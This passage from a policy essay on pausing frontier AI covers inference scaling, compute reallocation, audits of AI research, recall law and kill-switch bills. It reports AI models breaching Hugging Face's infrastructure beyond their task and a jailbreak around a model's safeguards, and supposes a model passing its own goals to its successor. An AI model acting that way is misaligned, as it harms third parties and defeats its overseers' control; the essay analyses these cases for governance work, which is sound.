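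The gains from using more tokens also depend on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to handle. If larger models generally benefit more on hard problems, limits on inference matter most for the strongest exempt models.

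On most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores flattened. Ruiloba Portilla's data are thin, mostly cover science and mathematics, and rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models. He did not study repeated attempts with selection, so his results are better evidence about a model that thinks for longer than about an attacker who runs a thousand attempts and checks each one.

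### What this means for limits on training

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens any rule that uses training compute to decide which models are dangerous. With 10,000 times as much inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for new training, might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times that limit.

Ord's example trades four orders of magnitude of inference for three of training, or 1.33 orders of inference for each order of training, which is close to what Ruiloba Portilla measured. They disagree about how far the trade can continue. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores flatten before extra inference can make up for three orders of magnitude less training, so he concludes that training limits are still useful. Ord acknowledges the plateaus but points out that companies are working to push them back. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing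 as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord also wants governments to keep training limits, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training.

For a pause, his most worrying case is someone who scales up inference enormously for only a few tasks. If a task normally costs 10 cents, using 100,000 times as much inference would raise the cost to $10,000, which is far too much for routine office work but affordable for a criminal gang that wants to break into one bank. A limit on a model's total use would probably miss this, since the job would be a tiny part of the total.

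Evaluators need to test exempt models with a large inference budget, because a model might be harmless at a dollar per task and dangerous at a thousand dollars. If the exemption has a risk ceiling, as it probably should, the regulator should apply it to the model's performance at the highest budget a determined attacker could afford. The regulator should also retest the model when somebody finds a better way to use inference, because the model may have become more dangerous even though its hash is the same.

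Inference scaling also has some safety advantages. If the best performance needs a lot of computing, stolen weights and open-weight models are less useful to anyone without many chips. But inference doesn't need one huge data centre, and Ord warns that as computing spreads across more sites and providers, governments will find it harder to track what people do with it.

### Sending the freed computing to customers

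A pause on training leaves a developer with many idle chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, treats serving outside customers as the safest commercial use for them. The group worries mainly that companies will build much more capable AI too quickly, and chips used to serve customers are not being used to train a new model. The companies would also keep earning money, which should make them resist the pause less.

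It sets out four options, from the simplest to the most demanding. The first is a stopgap under which companies may use their computing only to serve outside customers and must leave any spare capacity idle. The government could impose this with almost no preparation. The group recognises that companies might generate training data before the rule takes effect, and that their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

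A more lasting version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, or donate the computing to safety nonprofits. If the research is published, the regulator wouldn't have to decide which of it is really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But a company may not want to use its best methods in research it has to publish, which could make the research less useful. AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5% while everyone works out the details.

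As an alternative to the 70% rule, companies could use only older models for AI research. The most ambitious option is to limit risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might set the limit at 1% a month. If three companies each ran at that limit, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group calls such a limit "enormously high" but doubts that the United States could get much lower while staying ahead of China.

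The risk limit is the only one of the four that directly addresses a dangerous model already in use. If a company caught its current model trying to pass its own goals on to the next one, the company would have a strong incentive to withdraw the current model. However, the assessors would have to make difficult judgements under pressure from the companies, and a government could abuse the system to punish a company it disliked.

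The 100% and 70% rules could greatly increase the use of existing models. If a company used a share s of its computing to serve customers before the pause and has to use a share r afterwards, the amount of computing that serves customers grows by a factor of r/s, assuming the company has the same chips.

| Share serving customers before | Under the 70% rule | Under the 100% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3.7 times as much | 5.3 times as much |
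| 40% | 1.75 times | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

The 19% comes from a hypothetical example in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later proposal from the same group. In the example, a slowdown raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%, and the share for filters that detect misuse from 4% to 11%.

A 100% rule would need to count those filters as customer service, or companies would have to switch them off. It should also allow repairs. The strict version allows no retraining, even to close a gap in a model's safeguards, although most repairs would take very little compute. If a chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, a company with 100,000 of them could complete a repair of 10^22 FLOP in under two minutes.

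A 2.5-fold increase in inference would make each answer only slightly better. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve a model as much as three to ten times the training compute. By that estimate, a company that put the whole increase into longer reasoning would get the equivalent of about 1.5 to 2.5 times the training compute, and less as the gains from longer reasoning level off. The company would more likely use the increase to serve more customers. If its filters missed the same proportion of dangerous requests as before, 2.5 times as many would get through.

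IFP, an American think tank, has a similar plan, but it would take effect only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to shift chips and staff from that research to inference and new applications.

### Capping inference instead

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting how fast an AI system may compute when it runs, as well as how much computation is used to train it. Idle chips would then remain unused or be used outside AI.

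The better policy depends mostly on whether existing or future models are more dangerous. AI Futures Project is trying to delay future models, and using the chips to serve customers makes sense for that purpose. But someone who fears that today's models could cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks would not want to run them several times as much. OpenAI's own rating of Astra is a reason to take that fear seriously. A government could also use the extra computing power to run weaker models, which would meet much of the demand for everyday work at less risk.

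A cap is difficult in practice because the regulator must decide what to count. A cap on each task would limit long reasoning, but a user could split the task across several accounts, and repeated attempts would look like separate requests. To cap each system's speed, the regulator would have to decide whether a thousand copies that exchange messages are one system or a thousand. A cap on a model's total use is easier to measure, but it would restrict hospitals as well as hackers. It would also raise prices, and the people willing to pay most would not necessarily have the best uses.

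The unit used for a cap also matters, because inference keeps getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year, but another of his calculations gives 27-fold, so the figure is very uncertain. Some of the fall came from new, smaller models, which a pause would stop, but engineers could still improve the chips and software that run existing ones. A cap in chip-hours would therefore allow more work each year, while a cap on the number of tokens from a registered set of weights would not, since each token takes about the same arithmetic on any chip.

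A reasonable compromise would leave weaker exempt models uncapped and set a token limit for each of the strongest. The limit could be based on use in the three months before the pause was announced, so that developers couldn't inflate it by giving away access. The regulator could raise the limit at each renewal of the exemption if monitoring had kept up with use and no serious incident had occurred. Customers who use a model to find and patch security flaws should have a separate allowance, because attackers may be using open-weight models with no cap.

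### Using models to build their successors

A cap on the total use of existing models would do little to slow AI research, because a laboratory can make a lot of progress with a small share of its inference. These models can help with code and experiments, and they can also produce training data for a later model.

Ord describes how a developer could use extra inference to train successively better models. The developer first gives a model extra inference so that it produces better answers than usual. The developer then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference, and repeats the process with the new model.

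DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by searching through possible moves, training its network to predict the results of the search, and then searching again with the better network. Within 72 hours it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final network still reached 3,055, so training had built much of the skill into the weights.

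The process may stall much earlier for language models than for Go, because most work has no outcome as clear as winning a game. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to make the process work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions have since been met because inference is cheap, but public data can't establish whether companies are doing it.

A pause would block training above its compute limits, but a developer could still spend years using existing models to produce answers and storing them to train on later. A limit on AI research should therefore cover producing training data as well as running experiments.

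Three recent proposals restrict which models can do AI research. AI Futures Project would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security work and that Amodei calls it an experiment.

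METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how far each rule would hold research back. If the best model can do 27-hour tasks half the time, the best model from nine months earlier could do tasks of about five hours half the time.

| Rule | Time horizon of the best model allowed for AI research | Models already in use when it starts | Effect in a full pause |
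|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 25 hours | Already past the wait, if public | None after two weeks |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 15 to 18 hours | Probably not covered, since it is aimed at new models | None after three months |
| AI Futures Project's nine months | 5 hours | Covered if trained in the last nine months | None after nine months |
| Fixed capability ceiling | Depends on the ceiling | Covered if above the ceiling | Lasts as long as the pause |

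The waiting periods suit pacing much better than a pause. While companies keep developing new models, they always have a recent one that they can't yet use for research. In a pause they develop no new ones, so after nine months even the AI Futures rule would let a company use every model it has. A long pause therefore needs a fixed limit on how capable the models used for research can be. AI Futures Project thinks a single country could sustain such a limit only if it were fairly high. A lower limit would be more realistic under an international pause, because competitors abroad would face it too.

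Even under pacing, short waits may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept to throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

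These two analyses agree partly because both use AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent evidence. The same group favours capping the share of computing used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability) by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining the cap with an age limit or ceiling if politics allows, since the cap slows research immediately and the other measure has more effect later.

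Any of these rules has to define AI research. Amodei points out that companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently. Banning all such help would disrupt ordinary engineering, but banning only fully automated research would allow almost everything that happens now. A better rule for a pause would prohibit any use intended to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, with listed exceptions for testing, monitoring, approved repairs and published safety research. AI Futures Project warns that these exceptions could make the rule too easy to game, and it would drop them if necessary.

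The rule also has to cover outside customers. If it applied only to a developer's use of its own models, two laboratories could each rent the other's best model and continue their research.

### What an inspector would have to check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. For frontier AI, those actions can include how people use models as well as how developers train them. Inspectors would first need a complete list of a developer's chips, because the developer could otherwise obey a limit in one data centre and break it in another.

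Inspectors would also need to tell training from inference. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data to keep its weights up to date, while chips answering separate customers have much less to exchange. Inspectors could measure this traffic by attaching network taps to the cables between chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of the process attempting problems, which is inference. The developer could save those attempts and update the weights somewhere else, so a facility that only runs inference could still be doing part of a training run.

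Inspectors also have to check that the customers are genuine. A laboratory might send work to a company it secretly controls, or to a contractor that pays the normal price. The contractor could rent the model, generate ten million solutions to programming problems, keep the correct ones and sell them back to the laboratory. This would look like ordinary business in the laboratory's logs, so inspectors would need to see ownership records, large contracts and what the laboratory buys. AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying any AI-generated data from outside.

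The group would also ban companies from training on customer data or any other data they retain from use outside the company. Without this ban, millions of paying customers would produce training data for the next model. But a complete ban would hinder repairs. When a user finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards, the best examples for fixing the problem are in that user's conversations. A developer should be allowed to train on those conversations for a repair it has filed with the regulator, and should then delete them.

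Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job it runs, with the user, model, chips and time. For inference jobs, the log would also record whether the output feeds into training. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. Customer traffic that the company later trained on would count towards capabilities research.

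Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. The logs would record how many tokens these customers used but not what they said, so an auditor couldn't tell whether they were doing AI research. For the strongest models, the regulator may have to choose between limiting this service and accepting a gap in enforcement. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because an operator can wipe an AI's memory after it reads something private.

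| What the inspector needs to know | Available evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has declared all its chips | Sales records, power use, site visits, whistleblowers | Small or secret sites; computing rented through others |
| Whether chips are training or running a model | Job logs, network traffic, physical inspection | Attempts saved for later reinforcement learning |
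| Whether customers are independent | Accounts, contracts, ownership records | Contractors that return useful data |
| Whether customer outputs feed into training | Data records, training code, staff interviews | Paraphrased outputs; data kept for use after the pause |
| Whether a model is helping with AI research | Conversations, code, AI classifiers | Unrecorded conversations; borderline work |

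These checks would give an estimate, and a company could still cheat to some extent. The fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), claims that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all its computing, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That would still be far below the 66% in the paper's example, but a 6% error would be much too large for enforcing a ban. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which at 10^15 operations a second each could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about two days.

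Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods need the same audits as computing caps. To know whether a company is using a forbidden model for research, an inspector has to find out what all the company's chips are doing and check that it isn't getting the research done through another company's model. A rule about which model a company uses is therefore not much easier to enforce than one about computing.

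AI Futures Project thinks that within one country, auditors working inside the companies would be enough, backed by whistleblower protections and heavy penalties. The US government could search offices and compel testimony if it suspected fraud. Cryptographic proofs of what code ran can add some assurance, provided nobody has tampered with the hardware.

If countries distrust each other, inspectors would have to assume that a government might help hide violations. Scher and colleagues argue that reliable checks will at first require continuing physical access to the chips, because remote methods are at an early stage. They want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would reduce the need for inspections and allow more uses. AI Futures Project recommends preparing hardware that would restrict existing data centres to inference. It warns that if governments agreed to a pause before the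 hardware was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Many existing models would then go offline, including ones that nobody considers dangerous.

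## Deciding when to recall a model

Limits on retraining and use do not address a danger that an exempt model already had on the cut-off date, so the regulator also needs the power to recall a model and a way to decide when to use that power.

### A defect in one model or a danger in a whole class

Sometimes the problem is specific to one model. For example, a certain wording may get past its filters, or it may delete customers' files when a task goes badly. In other cases, the model works as its developer intended but belongs to a class that the pause treats as too dangerous to leave in use, such as models that can break into well-defended networks without human direction.

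Existing recall law mostly deals with defects. The regulator compares the product with what it should be, and the manufacturer resolves the matter by repairing it. A class recall is closer to a ban. A developer can't avoid it by showing that it took care, and a better filter may not help, because the objection is to what the model can do. The developer can argue only that its model doesn't belong to the class. Similarly, when US regulators banned the sale of lawn darts in 1988 after children had died, a manufacturer couldn't have avoided the ban by making better darts, because the danger came from throwing heavy, pointed objects.

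A regulator should be able to order a defect recall on its own authority, because speed matters. A class recall can take several companies' best products out of use at once, so the legislature or the treaty should define the class in advance. The order should then cover every model that fits the definition. If the exemption has a risk ceiling, that ceiling already defines the class, and a recall applies it to models whose abilities are discovered later.

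The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, blurred this distinction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. That would be a defect. But the order also covered Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. A gap in Fable's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos, so the government presumably objected to Mythos's abilities. In that case, other companies' models with similar abilities should have been withdrawn too, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

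### How drug and vehicle regulators decide

The FDA sorts recalls by severity. In a Class I recall, the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. In Class II, the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, harm is unlikely. The class affects how hard a company must work to reach everyone who has the product. The FDA usually assigns the class after the company has decided to act, so it is more useful for deciding how to run a recall than whether to start one.

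The FDA can't order a recall of most drugs. Congress has given it that power over food, medical devices, biological products such as vaccines, and controlled substances such as opioids. For other drugs, it has to ask the company, which usually agrees, partly because the FDA can seize stock, warn the public and start proceedings to withdraw the drug's approval. In those proceedings, the FDA must first produce evidence that raises serious questions about the drug's safety, and the company must then show that the drug is safe.

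An American carmaker must recall a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injury. Once the company decides such a defect exists, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers decide on most recalls before NHTSA gets involved. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but it has to prove the defect if the company fights the order in court. Courts have asked for a significant number of failures, and how many is significant depends partly on how important the part is to safety.

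The five-day rule would suit AI well, since developers often learn of a problem before anyone else. Counting failures would suit it less, because every copy of a hosted model has the same weights, so one well-documented failure is evidence about all of them. A regulator also can't wait for a significant number of catastrophes before ordering a recall.

Voluntary recalls can also come late, as the painkiller Vioxx shows. Merck began selling it in 1999. In November 2000, a trial with about 8,000 patients reported roughly four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, making Vioxx look worse by comparison. The drug got a stronger warning in 2002 and stayed on sale. Then a trial against a placebo, with about 2,600 patients, found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 patients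 on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If those cases were spread evenly over the 64 months of sales, there were about 1,400 to 2,200 a month, or roughly 63,000 to 100,000 in the 46 months between the first large warning and the withdrawal. Merck's explanation of the first trial might have been right, but until that was settled, patients bore the risk that it was wrong. Experts were still divided after the withdrawal, and in 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck should be allowed to sell the drug again.

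An AI developer could explain away a warning by blaming an unusual test or a customer's careless set-up. A recall rule therefore has to specify who bears the risk while the explanation is in doubt.

### Powers over AI models

The clearest recall power is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the last of these as the most extreme case. If a provider refuses, the Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

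Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. But it can demand that a model be withdrawn or recalled whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the harshest measure has the vaguest test. A pause law should make the test for recall the most specific.

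Article 93 also allows negotiation. The Commission's AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. The problem can then be fixed as quickly as it would be voluntarily, without relying on the company's goodwill afterwards. Drafters who borrow the wording should check the definitions, because for AI systems the Act uses "withdrawal" for stopping further supply and "recall" for taking back or disabling what customers already have.

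The United States has no equivalent law. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, sending a letter that imposed a licence requirement immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had long held that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible but the facts murky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful, noting that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than any particular output a foreigner had received.

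Even if courts accepted the theory, export law would be a poor basis for recalls. It deals with foreigners' access, so it is much better suited to a model that a hostile state might exploit than to one that damages its American users' systems.

In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would explicitly authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security to order these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The triggers are incidents that include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's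 *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 case, but those triggers don't fit that case well. Researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had lost control of the model or reported deaths or large losses. A pause law would need a trigger for dangers discovered before they cause damage. The bill may also miss models that only their developer uses, since Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying to deployed models.

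According to the same article, a developer that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers developers that earn at least $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, from a qualifying model. The fine would ruin the smallest of them, but a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than the maximum fine by leaving it on. A penalty based on revenue, as in Europe, would avoid this problem.

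Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that AI remains subject to state laws and general statutes in the meantime. Amodei describes the main state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, as transparency measures that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. A state can learn from these disclosures and reports that a model is dangerous, but the laws give it no way to withdraw the model. A state attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under ordinary consumer protection law, but would have to argue the case from scratch.

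### Responses short of shutdown

A regulator that can only ignore a danger or switch off a model will probably do too little about small dangers and act late on large ones. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses for developers who find a danger after release. A follow-up from the same group, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists five kinds of response that developers can combine.

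| Response | Possible example | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Suspend an account, or admit only vetted organisations | A few customers cause most of the risk |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | The harm depends on volume |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Turn off internet access or block hacking requests | The danger depends on a tool or a subject |
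| Limits on use cases | Bar the model from running power grids | A mistake matters much more in some settings |
| Shutdown | Stop serving the model to everyone | Nothing narrower works, or nobody yet knows what would |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds the option of moving operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version, and directs officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Going back to an earlier version is often the best choice during a pause, because the developer should still have the registered weights and customers would lose only the latest changes. It doesn't help if the registered version has the same defect.

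O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Preparation matters because a regulator can use only the limits that a developer has already built. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complained that the order left nothing between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world", but the government had ordered a step in between, a limit on users. The exemption should therefore require developers to show that they can apply each limit.

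The response narrowed after the shutdown. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. The order thus led to a 19-day withdrawal and then a correction. A regulator with better tools might have ordered the correction first. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration did ask Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused. Anthropic maintains that the flaw was minor.

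### Weighing the harm against the loss

A simple rule can make such disputes more precise. The regulator should consider withdrawing a model if

(H − S) × T > D + B × T

where H is the expected monthly harm from keeping the model in use, S is the monthly harm from whatever people would use instead, T is the length of the pause in months, D is the one-off cost of switching, and B is the monthly benefit that users would lose. The left side is the harm that withdrawal prevents, and the right side is what it costs. For a model withdrawn partway through a pause, T is the time remaining.

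Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model causes $50 million of expected harm a month and its substitutes would cause $10 million. Switching would cost $120 million, and users would lose $25 million of benefit a month.

| Length of pause | Harm prevented | Cost of withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $120 million | $195 million | Keep |
| 8 months | $320 million | $320 million | Even |
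| 12 months | $480 million | $420 million | Withdraw |
| 24 months | $960 million | $720 million | Withdraw |

A longer pause favours withdrawal here because the disruption from switching, D, happens only once. Dividing both sides by T gives H − S > B + D/T, and in a pause that lasts decades, D/T is close to zero. Withdrawal is then justified if the model does more extra harm each month than it brings in extra benefit. If it doesn't, no length of pause justifies withdrawal. In a pause of a few weeks, the disruption outweighs the other terms, which is one respectable reason why the companies that paused work in 2026 left their public products alone.

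If the developer can repair the model, T should be the time the repair will take. With the same invented numbers, a 19-day withdrawal would be worthwhile only if H were above roughly $225 million a month. The actual cost of a short withdrawal may be lower, because some customers will wait instead of switching, but the danger must still be serious to justify one.

S is the easiest term to forget, but it can determine whether a recall is justified. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found through the jailbreak, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration. If these results are right, H and S were nearly equal for that defect, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm. Because Anthropic had a stake in the result, a regulator should repeat the comparison before ordering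 a recall. This needn't take long when the alternative models are already on the market.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The first measure is close to H − S, and the other three help to estimate H. The regulator needs a scale like this because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if any jailbreak counted as a defect, it would have to recall every model.

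Attackers and ordinary users may also switch to different substitutes. A hospital that loses a hosted model will probably move to an older one from the same company, while a criminal may download an open-weight model with no safeguards. If attackers' switching raised S from $10 million to $25 million in the example, H − S would only equal B, and withdrawal would never pay off. A class recall also withdraws similar hosted models. That leaves people with fewer dangerous substitutes, which lowers S, but also fewer good ones, which raises B and D.

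The rule compares withdrawal only with doing nothing, so passing it isn't enough to justify withdrawal. Suppose that blocking the model's security tools would prevent $30 million of the $40 million in extra monthly harm, but would cost $10 million to introduce and cost users $5 million a month. Over a year, blocking the tools would bring a net gain of $290 million, compared with $60 million for withdrawal. The regulator should work out the net gain from each available response and choose the largest.

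### When regulators disagree about the harm

H is much harder to estimate than the other terms because it can depend on an event that has never happened. Suppose the $50 million consists of $20 million in everyday harm, such as fraud, and $30 million from a 0.3% monthly chance of a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. Two regulators could estimate that chance differently even if they agreed on everything else.

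| Monthly chance of the attack | H | Withdraw if the pause will last longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $30 million | No pause is long enough |
| 0.3% | $50 million | 8 months |
| 1% | $120 million | 1.4 months |

The permissive regulator who believes the top row and the cautious one who believes the bottom row are both reasonable, and experience won't settle their disagreement. For a one-year pause, the decision changes at a monthly chance of 0.25%. If nothing has happened in n months, statisticians can be 95% confident that the monthly chance is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.25% would take around 1,200 such months, or a century, so tests and near misses are better evidence than a clean record.

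The burden of proof in effect decides which row applies. If the regulator must prove the danger, as NHTSA must in court, the model stays in use until somebody can defend a high estimate of the risk. A developer that must prove safety, as drug companies must, has to withdraw the model unless somebody can defend a low estimate. Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave dangerously unclear who may use them and when that is justified. Deciding who bears the burden of proof would answer much of this.

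The burden of proof can change during a case. There is a good argument for letting a regulator briefly suspend a hosted model on fairly weak evidence, because the developer can switch the model back on but nobody can undo a catastrophe. The regulator should then have perhaps two weeks to give the developer written evidence that raises serious questions about safety. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it took Fable offline. If the written evidence is good enough, the developer should have to show that the model, or a repaired version, is safe enough to return. If the regulator can't produce the evidence, it should have to let the model back, and an independent tribunal should be able to enforce that.

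### Testing the rule on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's unreleased research model carried out most of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

The rule is easy to apply to the research model. It had no customers, so D and B were close to zero and nobody needed a substitute. Almost any value of H would justify withdrawal, however long the pause lasted. *OpenAI发布技术报告*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the model and its derivatives on 25 July. OpenAI would allow further use only for specific work in a restricted environment, which keeps most of the research value.

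OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, and in late August it was still the most capable model that commercial customers could buy. The version involved in the breach had run without the standard safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later test, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If the unprotected model had an H of $1 billion a month, a 100-fold drop would reduce it to $10 million. With the other invented figures used earlier, H − S would then be zero and Sol should stay on sale.

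The 100-fold figure is the weak point, because OpenAI measured it on its own product and it concerns a model that strays from its task, not a user who wants to attack someone. Businesses that build on a model through a programming interface also write their own instructions and often use their own software. If the reduction for them were only tenfold, H would be $100 million, and the rule would favour withdrawing Sol in any pause longer than about two months. A regulator would therefore have to test the model as customers run it. Even if the results were bad, requiring OpenAI's safeguards for all work with tools would probably be better than withdrawing the model from everyone.

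A class recall would have gone much further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity, including the cheaper Terra and the faster Luna. A rule against public models with that rating would have withdrawn all three, although OpenAI's account of the breach mentions neither Terra nor Luna. That would be the correct result if the legislature thinks that level of ability is unacceptable, but it would be excessive as a response to one breach by models without their usual safeguards.

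The case also shows how a warning can fail to reach the people who make decisions. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. A regulator should accept reports from victims as well as developers, because victims may discover an incident first.

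OpenAI now expects its on-call staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default for a model inside a laboratory, where a mistaken pause delays research by a few hours. It would be too drastic for a public model, because a false alarm could cut off hundreds of millions of people. If staff can't rule out an alert about a public model within 30 minutes, they should disable the tool or block the group of users behind the alert, and shut the model down only if that fails.

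## Carrying out a recall

How well a recall works depends mainly on who holds the copies. The developer and its cloud partners should hold every copy of a hosted model, and they can switch it off the same day. Nobody has a list of the people who hold copies of an open-weight model, so some of them may be impossible to find, like some owners of recalled cars.

### Ending public access to a hosted model

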